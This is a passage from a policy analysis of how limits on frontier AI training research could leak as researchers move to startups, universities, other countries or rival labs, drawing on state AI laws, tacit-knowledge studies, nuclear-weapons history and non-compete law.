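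The company's two lines of work would affect a cap on computing power differently. The number of operations (FLOP) in a training run is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the amount of data. If a model of the same size could learn as much from a tenth of the data, training it would take about a tenth of the operations, which would weaken a cap on FLOP.

The founders are also developing a "megakernel", a framework that lets a graphics processor train a model while it does other work. Some tasks leave the processor waiting for data from memory, while others keep it busy calculating, so combining them reduces idle time. Because this gets more operations out of each chip without reducing the number a training run needs, it would weaken a cap on chips but not a cap on FLOP. Asher Spector, one of the founders, argues that even a 10% improvement in each chip's performance could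 have significant economic value. Of MIRI's two drafts, only the broader one would be likely to cover a gain of that size.

None of Flapping Airplanes' founders came from a large AI developer. Aidan Smith had worked at Neuralink, a brain-implant company, while in college, and the brothers Asher and Ben Spector were graduate students at Stanford. GV's *Better Wings*, written by one of the company's investors, describes a team of high-school prodigies, mathematics olympians and researchers who have not adopted the industry's belief in scale. Researchers who leave large developers might join the company, but its founding is also a reason to doubt that restrictions on former employees would be enough. Investors have given newcomers $1.18 billion to work on training efficiency, and a ban on hiring from licensed developers would barely affect the founding team.

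### Whether existing thresholds would cover them

The table shows how much of its reported funding each of four neolabs would have to spend in a year to reach Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion trigger.

| Company | Reported funding | Share needed in one year | Product on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | 83% | None |
| Flapping Airplanes | $1.18 billion | 85% | None |
| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion | 50% | Tinker, a tool for adapting models |
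| SSI | $8 billion | 12.5% | None reported |

Discovery Loop would have to spend about $23 million per person to cross the rule's spending threshold. If it wanted its money to last two years, it would spend about $600 million a year and stay outside the rule. SSI has enough money to cross the threshold several years in a row.

Google's supply of computing power makes Discovery Loop's spending harder to measure. If Google provides the chips in return for shares, or below the market price, the startup's cash spending will understate the resources behind its research. A spending threshold would need a rule for valuing such support, or companies could stay below it by receiving computing time instead of cash.

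California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 classify developers by training compute and revenue. Both require developers to disclose how they manage risks and to report incidents. They do not restrict research, but a legislature could borrow their definitions for a law that did. In the text reproduced by the law database AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version engrossed before final passage, uses the same two tests, and the law firm Latham & Watkins gives the same thresholds in its analysis of the Act.

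A company that sells nothing will not meet the revenue test, however much it spends on research. SSI could spend its entire $8 billion in one year without becoming a large frontier developer. Discovery Loop and Flapping Airplanes would also fall outside the revenue test until they had customers. The spending trigger might not cover them at first either, but it could later if they spent quickly enough.

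Counting affiliates probably would not change the result for Discovery Loop. Both laws define an affiliate by control, so Alphabet's revenue would count only if Alphabet controlled the startup or another company controlled both. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the funding round, and Alphabet was one of several other investors. Discovery Loop has not disclosed its valuation, so Alphabet's stake is hard to estimate, but a minority investment would not normally give Alphabet control.

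A legislature could instead attach a research limit to the lower tier, which has no revenue test. At the illustrative price above, either startup could afford a run of 10^26 operations. But the laws count operations per model, including later modifications, not across all of a company's experiments. If each of Discovery Loop's 5,000 loops used 2 × 10^22 operations to modify the same model, the total would reach 10^26, and any further work would take the model over the threshold. If each loop instead used those operations to train a separate small model, none of the models would come close. Flapping Airplanes has even less reason to approach the threshold, because the better its methods work, the fewer operations it needs.

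The laws appear to count the original training run when a developer modifies an existing model. A startup that adapted a publicly available model might therefore cross the threshold and become a frontier developer, even if its own contribution were small. It could avoid this by starting from a smaller model.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added the revenue test to the bill, with a threshold of $100 million, to avoid over-burdening smaller startups. According to a later committee analysis, legislators raised the threshold to $500 million in response to opposition. A revenue test makes sense for a disclosure law, because a large company can more easily pay people to prepare reports. It makes less sense for a research limit, because a method can be just as effective whether or not its inventor has revenue.

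By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, with the aim that "large frontier developer" should cover "well-resourced frontier developers". A company with $1.2 billion from investors is well-resourced in any ordinary sense, so the department could reasonably propose a test based on funding or spending. But it can only make recommendations, so a startup could continue its work under the current definition until the legislature acted. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power.

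### The return to OpenAI

Startups also lose people to larger AI companies, including the ones their founders left. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised about $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in July 2025. Six months later, her cofounders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI, along with Sam Schoenholz, a founding team member. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that at least two more researchers were leaving that week, one of them for OpenAI. Another Thinking Machines cofounder, Andrew Tulloch, had gone to Meta in 2025, as had Daniel Gross, a cofounder of Safe Superintelligence (SSI).

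Kahn and Goldman think pay was probably one reason for the departures. Large companies can offer more cash, and their shares are less risky and often easier to sell. A former OpenAI researcher in contact with the startup's staff told Kahn and Goldman that the departures were mainly about money. Computing power may also have mattered. The largest companies buy so many chips that suppliers give them priority, whereas a startup may struggle to get enough. But a startup without customers can use most of its chips for research, while an established company also needs chips to run its products.

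The former researcher also described frustration with the startup's unclear product plans, though those problems had apparently eased. At OpenAI, the three returning staff were to work under the head of applications instead of the head of research, which may mean they wanted to build products.

Under a lab-bound rule, large companies could still pay more and supply more chips, but they could not let anyone continue restricted research. They would also have less reason to outbid a startup for a specialist whose work they could not legally use. Some might still do so to weaken a competitor, a motive the former researcher suggested in OpenAI's case.

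Leakage would fall if people did return, and the formula in the previous section does not account for this. If 20 of the 50 leavers went back and stopped doing restricted work, with productivity still at 30%, leakage would fall from 10% to 6%. But the startup would keep their methods, and the people who had learned from them could continue the work.

### Corporate research and new firms

*Entrepreneurial Spillovers from Corporate R&D* (Babina and Howell, 2018) offers better evidence of how often research staff leave to start firms than a few famous companies do. Babina and Howell used US Census data from 1990 to 2008 to link employees' careers to the research spending of their employers, which were publicly traded companies. They counted departures in which a former employee became one of the five highest earners at a firm founded within three years, a measure that includes early employees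 as well as founders. They then examined how departures changed when the same company changed its research spending, controlling for changes in its state and industry.

Doubling research spending predicted an 8.4% increase in the rate of departures to startups. If 10 out of every 1,000 employees would otherwise have left for a startup, about 11 would leave after the doubling. Across the whole sample, above-median changes in research spending produced 8,291 more startups than below-median changes, or 7.7% of the employee-founded startups in the data. Research spending had no effect on moves to established companies or on how many employees stayed.

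A new technology might lead companies to spend more on research and also encourage people to found startups, so Babina and Howell used changes in federal and state tax credits, which alter the cost of research but should not directly affect whether employees found firms. This method gave an estimate about five times as large as the 8.4% figure. They still prefer the 8.4% figure, because the tax-credit method may measure the effect of unusually marginal projects instead of average research spending.

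Their explanation is that research produces ideas the employer does not value very highly, and employees take some of these elsewhere. The startups were often in a different industry from the old employer and were more likely to have venture capital. The effect was not smaller in states that strictly enforced non-competes, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that employees were stealing ideas the employer wanted to keep.

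A research limit could lead more researchers to leave by making their ideas less valuable to their employer. An efficient training method might be one of a licensed developer's most valuable assets before the rule and almost useless to it afterwards. If the employer could no longer use the method but a startup could, Babina and Howell's explanation would predict more departures.

Applied directly, their numerical result would predict fewer. If the rule made a company cut its research, employees would have fewer new ideas to take with them. The two predictions may apply at different times. Just after the rule took effect, staff would have many unfinished projects that they could continue only elsewhere. Several years later, those projects would be old, and the company would have produced few replacements.

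The 8.4% figure is not a reliable basis for forecasting departures from AI companies, because it covers all types of employees at public companies in an earlier period and measures a response to spending, not to a ban. AI researchers also move between established companies. Infobae reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each hired a leading Google researcher in the summer of 2026. If both employers are licensed developers, such a move causes no leakage because the researcher remains under the rule.

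### Universities

Universities cannot match the computing power of a large AI company, which is one reason people with ambitious projects leave. The Spector brothers left graduate study at Stanford for a company that could raise over $1 billion, and Radical Ventures lists professorships among the backgrounds of neolab founders. California's SB 53 sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing. Such a cluster would help safety researchers, but it could also help the academic in case (b) unless the state limited its uses.

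She may not need much computing power to cause leakage. Suppose she tests 50 ideas with a run of 10^22 FLOP each. At the illustrative price, the runs would cost about $700,000, which a well-funded group could afford. Testing all 50 at 10^24 FLOP each would cost about $70 million. She could instead publish the small experiments and let richer readers decide which ideas to test further. A startup with a secret method would have to pay for the larger tests itself or find a partner it trusted.

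Anyone can use a published result, including licensed developers. Unless the rule also stopped these developers from adopting new methods, it would move the search for such methods to places with fewer chips, but the companies would still benefit from the discoveries made there. Enforcing a ban on adoption would require inspectors to examine the developers' training code, which would be much harder than checking whether they had closed a research project.

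The university itself would be outside the state-law thresholds because large research universities do not train models with more than 10^26 operations. Their revenues are well above $500 million, so the revenue test would not exempt them. A limit based on revenue alone would cover a large university, including its chemistry department, but not SSI.

The government may have more influence over a university than over a startup, because it pays for much of the research. It could make funding conditional on complying with the limit, as NIH did with recombinant DNA research. The condition would not bind an academic with enough private money to do without public grants, and small experiments on training methods are cheap enough for private donors to fund.

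### Other countries

Emigrating is harder than changing jobs within a city. The founders of Discovery Loop left Google for a company in Palo Alto, and the Thinking Machines founders who returned to OpenAI stayed in California.

The difference is greater for teams. Suppose that each of four colleagues has a 90% chance of agreeing to join a nearby startup but only a 50% chance of agreeing to emigrate. If they decide independently, the chance that all four agree is 66% for the startup and 6% for the move abroad. In practice, their decisions would affect one another. A researcher may refuse even an excellent offer because of a partner's career or a child's school, and her refusal may persuade the others to stay.

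Visas can discourage emigration or encourage it. An American may have to wait for permission to work in another country. A foreign researcher in the United States may depend on her employer to sponsor her visa, and if she resigns, she has to find another sponsor or leave. An established startup might sponsor her, but starting her own company would be harder. Returning to her own country could be the simplest way to continue the research. A government that made it easier for foreign researchers to found companies would reduce the pressure to emigrate, but it would also make domestic leakage easier.

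A country could attract researchers with fast residence permits, research money and access to a large computing cluster, but only if it could obtain enough chips, which export controls make difficult in some places. A shortage of chips also makes efficient training methods more valuable, because developers have to get more from the chips they have. An emigrant who specialised in training efficiency might therefore be most welcome in a country with relatively few chips.

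Kahn and Goldman write that the Chinese startups DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have built models competitive with those of the leading American companies without competing for the same talent. If that remains true, many employees of American developers would be unlikely to move to some of the strongest developers abroad. Researchers with family or professional ties to China might be more willing to move. China has reportedly limited travel by some of its own AI staff, so a researcher who moved there might worry about whether she could leave again.

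A foreign developer could avoid most of these obstacles by hiring the researcher to work remotely or by opening an office near her home. She would then remain under the government's jurisdiction, even if the rest of the company did not, and the government could later extend the rule to her, as it could to a startup in Palo Alto. It would have much less power over someone who had moved permanently to a country that rejected the rule. So a few emigrations could matter more than a larger number of moves to domestic startups.

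### Why people moved

The recent moves between these companies had causes other than a limit on research. Fortune (2026) reports that Dean saw more freedom to make decisions outside a public company. His departure came on the day Google reorganised its AI division. The people who returned to OpenAI seem to have moved largely for money, though computing power and product plans may have mattered too.

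Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 suggests that a limit might even keep some people from leaving. Coxon warned about the dangers of increasingly powerful AI and, as Singh reports, argued that competition between developers could make it harder to put safety first. He wanted companies and governments to coordinate more. A rule that slowed all the leading developers might give someone with his views less reason to resign.

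The training pauses of 2026 would not show conclusively how researchers would respond to a lasting limit. Researchers who objected to a short pause could wait for it to end, especially if leaving meant losing shares, but they could not wait out a permanent rule.

A government also could not measure the effect of its rule by counting new startups. The Economist's figures imply that about 14 or 15 neolabs were already appearing each year. If 20 appeared in the year after the rule, most would probably have appeared anyway, and generous investors might explain the additional five or six.

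The difference-in-differences method that Furman and colleagues used for stem cells would be more informative. Suppose that among researchers whose work the rule restricts, 8% left in the year before it took effect and 18% left in the year after. Among colleagues at the same companies in unrestricted fields, the share rose from 8% to 12%. The estimated effect of the rule is the ten-point rise minus the four-point rise, or six percentage points. That estimate could still be wrong if investors had become especially interested in the restricted field, or if the rule also affected the colleagues. To find out how much research had leaked, the government would have to learn where the additional leavers went and what they worked on.

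## Tacit knowledge and what a departing researcher carries

What departing researchers can do in a new job depends partly on what they bring from the old one. Suppose the team in case (a) got its tenfold saving from a new rule for adjusting a model during training. The formula fits on one line, but it has four numerical settings that someone must choose before training starts, and only a few combinations work.

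If each of the four settings has five plausible values, there are 625 combinations. A test run of 10^21 FLOP would cost about $1,400 at the illustrative price in the previous section, so testing every combination would cost about $870,000. Running five one-day tests at a time would take 125 days. The founder remembers good values for two of the settings and knows that three of the five values for a third make training collapse. That leaves ten combinations, which he could test in two days for $14,000. A skilled outsider who knew the formula would not try all 625 either, so the real saving would be smaller, but it could still be months of work.

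### Files, ideas, failures, skill and contacts

Files are the easiest thing to control. The code, the experiment logs and the list of working settings are stored on the company's machines, which can record downloads. A search can find copies, though it may come too late, and a court can order the founder to return or delete them.

The founder can take an idea that he can state in a sentence, such as the formula, without copying a file. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies*. Amodei was asking for help against Chinese espionage, so he had a reason to stress the danger, but a secret can easily be both expensive to find and short enough to memorise. The founder cannot give the formula back, because he would still know it. A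 rule could forbid him to disclose or use it, and an inspector who read the startup's training code might recognise it there, but would then have to rule out that a new colleague had invented it independently.

Knowledge of what failed is harder to restrict. If a court ordered the founder not to use it, he would have to repeat experiments he knew would fail. A breach would be hard to detect, because the only sign of it would be tests the startup did not run.

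A departing researcher also has practical skill. He might look at a graph of a model's errors and tell that training will collapse the next day, without being able to explain how he knows. He would use the same skill in any job that involved training models, so a government could stop him from using it only by keeping him out of that work.

Finally, he knows which former colleague solved which problem and who might be willing to leave. A rule could bar him from recruiting them for a time. An inspector could check the startup's staff list but could not check every phone call.

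| What leaves | Search for it? | Return it? | Forbid its use? | Detect its use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Yes | Yes, though copies may remain | Yes | Often, from downloads and copied code |
| Ideas that fit in a sentence | No, unless written down | No | Yes | Sometimes, from the new employer's code |
| Knowledge of what failed | No, unless written down | No | In theory | Almost never |
| Practical skill | No | No | Only by forbidding the work | Yes, but it looks like ordinary competence |
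| Contacts | Partly, in messages | No | Yes, for recruitment | Yes for hiring, rarely for conversations |

RAND, a research organisation, contrasts a company's algorithmic insights with its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The company can keep the weights in one secure place, but the insights are far harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people.

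### Learning from papers and learning from people

In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), the physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists have *tacit knowledge*, meaning skill and judgement that they have not written down and often cannot. If much of AI research depends on it, a departing researcher is worth more to a startup than published papers, and the movement of people matters more than that of documents.

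In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed seven British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that operates at atmospheric pressure. He could tell whether a laboratory had acquired the necessary knowledge by whether its laser worked. A Canadian defence laboratory had run the first TEA laser in 1968 and kept it secret for two years. Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded learned through visits, telephone calls or new staff. Of the 12 main transfers of information that he mapped, four involved a person moving for a long period.

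Some of what visitors learned at a successful laboratory was trivial once they had seen it. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives the example of a heavy capacitor. Anyone working from a circuit diagram would put it on the bench, but then the wire to the electrode would be too long for the laser to work. Visitors saw that it had to hang in a metal frame close to the electrode. The experts could also be wrong about their own device. One laboratory gave others the impression that they had to machine the electrodes very precisely, which one group found impossible. An American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail instead, with complete success.

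Some of what Collins observed was ordinary secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article always contained enough to prove success but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. With complete articles, some readers might have managed to build the laser. The comparison with AI is also imperfect because software can be copied exactly. Publishing the full training code, with the settings, is closer to sending someone the laser than describing it. But the code doesn't show how the researcher found the settings or what she would change if the next model were ten times as large.

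Collins's later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), shows how much one visitor can convey in a week. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals could keep vibrating for a very long time. This is usually measured by the quality factor, which is higher when the vibration dies away more slowly. The Russians claimed values of up to 400 million, but until 1999 nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million. A group from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian scientist then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading. The Russian returned in the summer of 1999, and after another week they succeeded. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

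The visitor had brought several tricks. He hung each crystal from a very short loop of fine silk, which he greased by running it across his nose or behind his ear. But the Glasgow scientists thought they had mainly learned patience from him. They had been accepting a result after a morning's work, while he would go on for days, changing the conditions by tiny amounts. The founder's memory of those 625 combinations would be useful in the same way, because an outsider who tried 30 and failed might reasonably conclude that the method did not work.

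Collins distinguishes knowledge that people conceal from knowledge that they don't think to mention, can only demonstrate, or don't realise they have. A fifth kind, such as the ability to form sentences in one's own language, played no part in the sapphire case. These distinctions would limit any rule that required departing staff to declare what they knew, because even a cooperative researcher couldn't list a habit whose importance she had never noticed.

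An Australian group briefly reported an independent measurement in July 1999, using tungsten wire, so personal contact was not the only way to succeed. Missing skill accounted for only part of the 20 years, since Russian and Western scientists also had weak ties and some in the West doubted the claims.

### Nuclear weapons

The British atomic bomb is the closest precedent for former employees trying to repeat their old employer's work. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the world would partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons, and anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent much of the work instead of copying it.

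More than 20 British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the American wartime laboratory. When the United States ended the collaboration in 1946, they had to leave their written records behind. They helped compile a working manual from memory and hoped to copy the American bomb without repeating the research. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, building the bomb took them five years, longer than the original had taken. They could list the components and explain the principle, but nobody in the group knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. Losing the records also slowed them down, because they had to repeat experiments whose numerical results were in the files at Los Alamos.

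In the Soviet project, by contrast, a spy, Klaus Fuchs, had supplied a detailed description and diagram of the American bomb, but nobody on the team had worked at Los Alamos. The team took four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken.

These times depended on more than tacit knowledge. Both countries had to produce plutonium as well as design a weapon, and other parts of the British government were slow to release skilled staff. MacKenzie also draws on interviews with American designers, who said that a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Some of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to emphasise experience that only testing could provide. But colleagues at the same laboratories who supported a ban did not deny that such experience mattered.

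### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, one of the two American weapons laboratories, began testing whether outsiders could design a bomb without secret information. It gave the task to two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden later joined, and Pipkorn left. The physicists could use the open literature and Livermore's computers, but could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that the committee members' facial expressions would not give anything away.

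The physicists chose a plutonium implosion bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem than the simpler type dropped on Hiroshima. They completed the design in about three person-years. The National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records, reports that James Frank, the project's editor, told the physicists the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Dobson said its power would have been of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

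This is good evidence that people from outside an existing weapons programme can design a weapon. But Frank placed the three physicists in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and doubted that just any three could have done it. They also knew that a bomb was possible, which gave them a great advantage over the scientists of 1943. Two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, found that calculations with the laboratory's own programs disagreed with the team's results. Censors removed much of their critique, as the Nuclear Museum explains, so it is hard to tell how serious the disagreement was.

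Livermore never built the bomb. *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), a blog post on nuclear history, points out that designing a weapon on paper is very different from producing the plutonium, casting the explosives and assembling the parts. The experiment therefore fits the British experience. Clever newcomers could work out the principles, but much of the difficulty lay in building the weapon.

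In AI, the step from design to working product is often shorter. A training method is software, so whoever writes it can try it the same afternoon on rented chips. The Nth Country result therefore seems more relevant than the British project to the academic's small experiments, but it is less relevant to a frontier training run, where thousands of chips have to work together for weeks and faults keep occurring. A leaver who has managed such runs would be valuable to a startup even if every method had been published.

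### Limits on what people do with their knowledge

A common objection to restrictions on researchers who leave is that nobody can control the knowledge in someone's head. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes a legal version of this objection, arguing that non-disclosure agreements and trade-secret law may limit disclosure of particular information but do not stop expertise and general insights from spreading as researchers change jobs.

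The objection rules out every kind of control only if nobody can remove the knowledge, nobody can tell whether a person is using it, one person knows enough to be useful, and the knowledge stays valuable for longer than any restriction lasts. Only the first of these claims is plainly true. And the government only needs the founder to refrain from using his formula in restricted research, not to forget it, just as the law forbids a locksmith to break into houses but lets him know how to open their doors.

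Whether anyone could tell that a departing researcher was using what he learned at his old employer depends on the rule. If he may do the research but may not use the employer's secrets, an inspector has to trace each idea to its source. That is difficult for a formula and nearly impossible for his knowledge of what failed. If the rule forbids the research itself, as MIRI's Article VIII would, the inspector does not have to trace the ideas, but she still has to find the project and recognise it as forbidden research.

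One person often does not know enough to reproduce a method. The British had more than 20 people from Los Alamos and still lacked important skills. Suppose a founder's method depends on know-how in four areas, and his former team has eight members, two who know each area. A startup that hired three of them would lack at least one area. If it hired four at random, it would cover all four areas only 23% of the time, though a sensible founder would choose one from each. A government could therefore limit how many members of a team may work together for a year or two, while leaving each of them free to take a job. The limit would be much less effective if team members he had not hired answered the founder's questions by telephone, or if he found a capable newcomer to fill the gap.

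### How quickly AI know-how loses value

How long know-how keeps its value matters most for rules that make departing researchers wait, because the wait is useful only if the know-how loses much of that value in the meantime.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* separates progress that all developers share from the advantages of particular companies. Shared progress reduced the computing power needed for a given score on a broad multiple-choice test by a factor of 7.5 between models released from late 2022 to September 2023 and those released from July 2024 to March 2025. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, which implies a factor of roughly 3.4 a year.

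At that rate, the rest of the field would need about 22 months to match the founder's tenfold saving by other means. After a year's wait, his advantage would fall to about threefold. At the sixtyfold yearly rate at the top of the range in *The Closing Window*, it would disappear in less than seven months.

This calculation assumes that other people's improvements replace his method, but they might combine with it instead. If so, he could return after two years, adopt everything the field had published, and still need only a tenth of the computing power his rivals needed. His advantage would end only when somebody else discovered the same method. If, for example, ten outside groups each had a 10% chance of finding it in a year, the chance that none of them had found it would be 35% after one year and 12% after two.

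There seems to be no good estimate of how likely outsiders are to discover an AI training method independently. The history of the TEA laser suggests that the likelihood varies a great deal, and that an idea that is obvious once explained can still take outsiders a long time to find. A British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more complicated version, but the simpler design had apparently not occurred to them.

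A developer can match a rival's model without finding the rival's method, by using more computing power or by training on the rival's outputs. The lag of open models, whose weights anyone can download, is therefore an imperfect measure of how long secrets last, though people sometimes use it as one. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, as Kahn and Goldman noted, did not draw on the leading American companies' pool of staff, so they did not have to hire from OpenAI to get whatever know-how they needed. But *Secret Sauce* estimates that DeepSeek used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, compared with about 60 times for Microsoft, which mostly built smaller models. Under a cap on computing power, an efficient method could therefore stay valuable long after open models had caught up in capability.

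The same data suggest that know-how doesn't always transfer even within a company. Adjusted for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Some of that difference reflects specialisation or luck, so a startup that hired people from an efficient company could still train an inefficient model.

Secrecy slows the rate at which a departing researcher's knowledge loses value. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that if companies keep their innovations to themselves, developers with less computing power will catch up more slowly, although they will still catch up eventually as long as some progress is shared. A researcher who leaves gets around this secrecy for a while. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026), which models how the best solution to a problem improves, finds that people who can see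 the current best solution can make small improvements to it, while outsiders have to beat it without seeing it. A researcher has seen that solution when she resigns, but her knowledge goes out of date as her former colleagues move ahead.

A lab-bound rule would weaken this effect, because it would stop the former colleagues from moving ahead. If most progress in training methods has been coming from licensed developers, the founder's formula could still be the best available three years after the rule began. A government that based a waiting period on the pace of progress before the rule would probably make it too short.

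### AI systems that do research

AI systems could reduce the value of a leaver's experience. If the startup had enough chips, someone who had never worked at a licensed developer could have an automated agent test the 625 combinations overnight. The founder's memory of the settings would then save some money but little time, though the formula might be harder to replace.

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of invention by trying to make language models forget well-known computer-science algorithms, then asking the models to work them out from what they still knew. The models failed on nearly half, but did better on algorithms with a simple structure or central idea. Their success rate also dropped sharply when the researchers merely prevented them from mentioning the algorithm's name. Because the forgetting was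 imperfect, Zhao and colleagues treat the success rate as an approximate upper limit on what the models could invent.

The experiment covered textbook algorithms, and newer systems may do better. If the pattern holds for training methods, agents will replace a departing researcher's knowledge of settings and failures sooner than her less obvious ideas. A one-line formula based on a simple idea might be among the first things they rediscover.

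The other possibility is that AI makes experienced people more productive than newcomers. A researcher who knows which questions are worth asking could direct a hundred agents, while a novice would have them run useless experiments. Nuclear history gives this some support. Iraq bought furnaces, computers and weapons-related programs for its bomb project but had no weapon by 1991. MacKenzie identifies a shortage of skilled people as a major weakness, though Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor. The comparison is limited because AI research systems, unlike furnaces, can increasingly decide what to try next.

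The table compares the two possibilities using hypothetical figures. Each figure is one person's output outside a licensed developer, as a percentage of what an experienced researcher produced inside one before the rule.

| | Leaver | Newcomer | Part of the leaver's output due to experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without research agents | 30% | 10% | 67% |
| Agents mostly replace experience | 60% | 50% | 17% |
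| Agents multiply experience | 60% | 20% | 67% |

In both cases with agents, each departure leads to twice as much outside research. But if agents replace experience, keeping the leaver away achieves little, because a newcomer could do almost as much. A restriction on former staff therefore makes sense only if experience remains scarce. Otherwise, the government would have to restrict the research itself or access to the agents and chips.

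When agents automate research, they record their instructions, experiments and failures, so some of what a researcher used to remember will be in the company's logs. A researcher who leaves without those logs may have only a vague idea of why a method works. Copying them could give a startup several years of negative results that no human team could have memorised.

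## Non-competes, garden leave and the California ban

Employers already use contracts to keep departing staff, and what they know, away from rivals. A *non-compete* bars a former employee from working for or founding a competitor for a set time. The founder's non-compete might forbid him to develop general-purpose AI models for anyone else for 12 months. If he started his company anyway, his old employer could ask a court to order him to stop (an injunction) and could claim damages. The employer would not have to trace his ideas to their source, or show that he had copied a file or used a secret, because taking up the work is itself the breach.

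### What courts ask of a non-compete

English courts treat a non-compete as an unenforceable restraint of trade by default. According to the law firm Ward Hadaway's *Restrictive covenants and reform*, an employer can enforce one only by showing that it protects a legitimate business interest and is reasonable in scope, duration and geographical area. *The UK Government Signals Reform Of Non-compete Clauses* (2026), a note by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, lists confidential information, customer relationships, trade connections and a stable workforce as legitimate interests, but a wish to avoid competition is not enough.

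A developer could easily show that an unpublished training method is confidential. It would have more trouble defending a clause that kept a training specialist out of every software company, since most of them have no use for the method. The Department for Business and Trade expects courts to accept non-competes longer than 12 months only in exceptional circumstances, according to its *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025).

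A court can remove an overly broad part of a non-compete and still enforce the rest. In *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* (2019), the UK Supreme Court considered a six-month clause that barred a former executive from being "interested" in a competing business, which would have stopped her from owning even a few shares in one. The court found this too wide, but it deleted those words and upheld the rest of the clause.

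Many American courts apply a similar test. According to Griswold's (2026) policy brief, *Ban Noncompete Agreements Nationwide*, a non-compete must be no more burdensome than its purpose requires and must not cause the employee undue hardship or injure the public. Griswold counts four states that ban non-competes entirely: California, Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma. Nine more, and the District of Columbia, ban them below an income threshold, which a well-paid AI researcher would probably exceed.

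People also obey clauses that a court would reject. In a British survey that the Department for Business and Trade cites, about half of respondents thought their employer would probably enforce a non-compete. Anyone who fights one and loses generally has to pay the employer's legal costs as well. A startup's investors might cover those costs for a founder, but few would for a junior engineer.

### Garden leave and Google DeepMind

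An employee on *garden leave* has resigned or received notice but is still employed. Her employer pays her but gives her no work, and she may not start another job because she still owes the employer loyalty. A non-compete takes effect only when the employment ends. France, Germany and Italy require the employer to pay her during the non-compete, but Britain does not, according to Mondaq's *Government Announces Plans To Limit Non-competes In New Legislation*.

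Paying people to wait would cost a large AI company little. If 50 researchers left and each received a salary of $500,000 for a year, the company would pay $25 million, or 2.5% of the $1 billion in yearly spending at which Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating a developer. The researchers would still lose most of their usual pay if most of it came in shares and they received none while they waited.

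Google DeepMind reportedly uses both non-competes and garden leave in Britain. TechSpot, relaying anonymous interviews in Business Insider, reports six-month restrictions for many staff on projects such as the Gemini models and up to a year for senior researchers. Some spend that time on garden leave. Chang and Hsiao, also relying on other outlets, report in *DeepMind introduces non-compete clause for certain UK employees amid AI talent competition* that restricted staff receive their full salary. Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively because the work was sensitive.

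In March 2025 Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind employees contacted him every week "in despair" about escaping their notice periods and non-competes. He called the agreements an abuse of power, though as an executive at a rival he had an interest in hiring these people. One former employee told Business Insider that a year is "forever in AI" and asked who would hire someone who could not start until then. Others had lost offers from startups that would not wait for them.

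A government that wanted to slow leakage might see these complaints as evidence that the restrictions work. Even six months' leave would shrink the founder's tenfold saving to about 5.4-fold, at the pace of shared progress in the *Secret Sauce* study. But the restrictions also delay researchers who want to make a rival's models safer.

### Reform in Britain

Britain plans to restrict non-competes, partly because technology startups dislike them. About 5 million employees in Great Britain have a non-compete, typically lasting around six months, according to the Department for Business and Trade. Its working paper of November 2025 offered options including a ban, a limit on length, a ban below a salary threshold, and a ban below a threshold with a three-month limit for people who earn more. The competition regulator, the CMA, argued for reform in its response.

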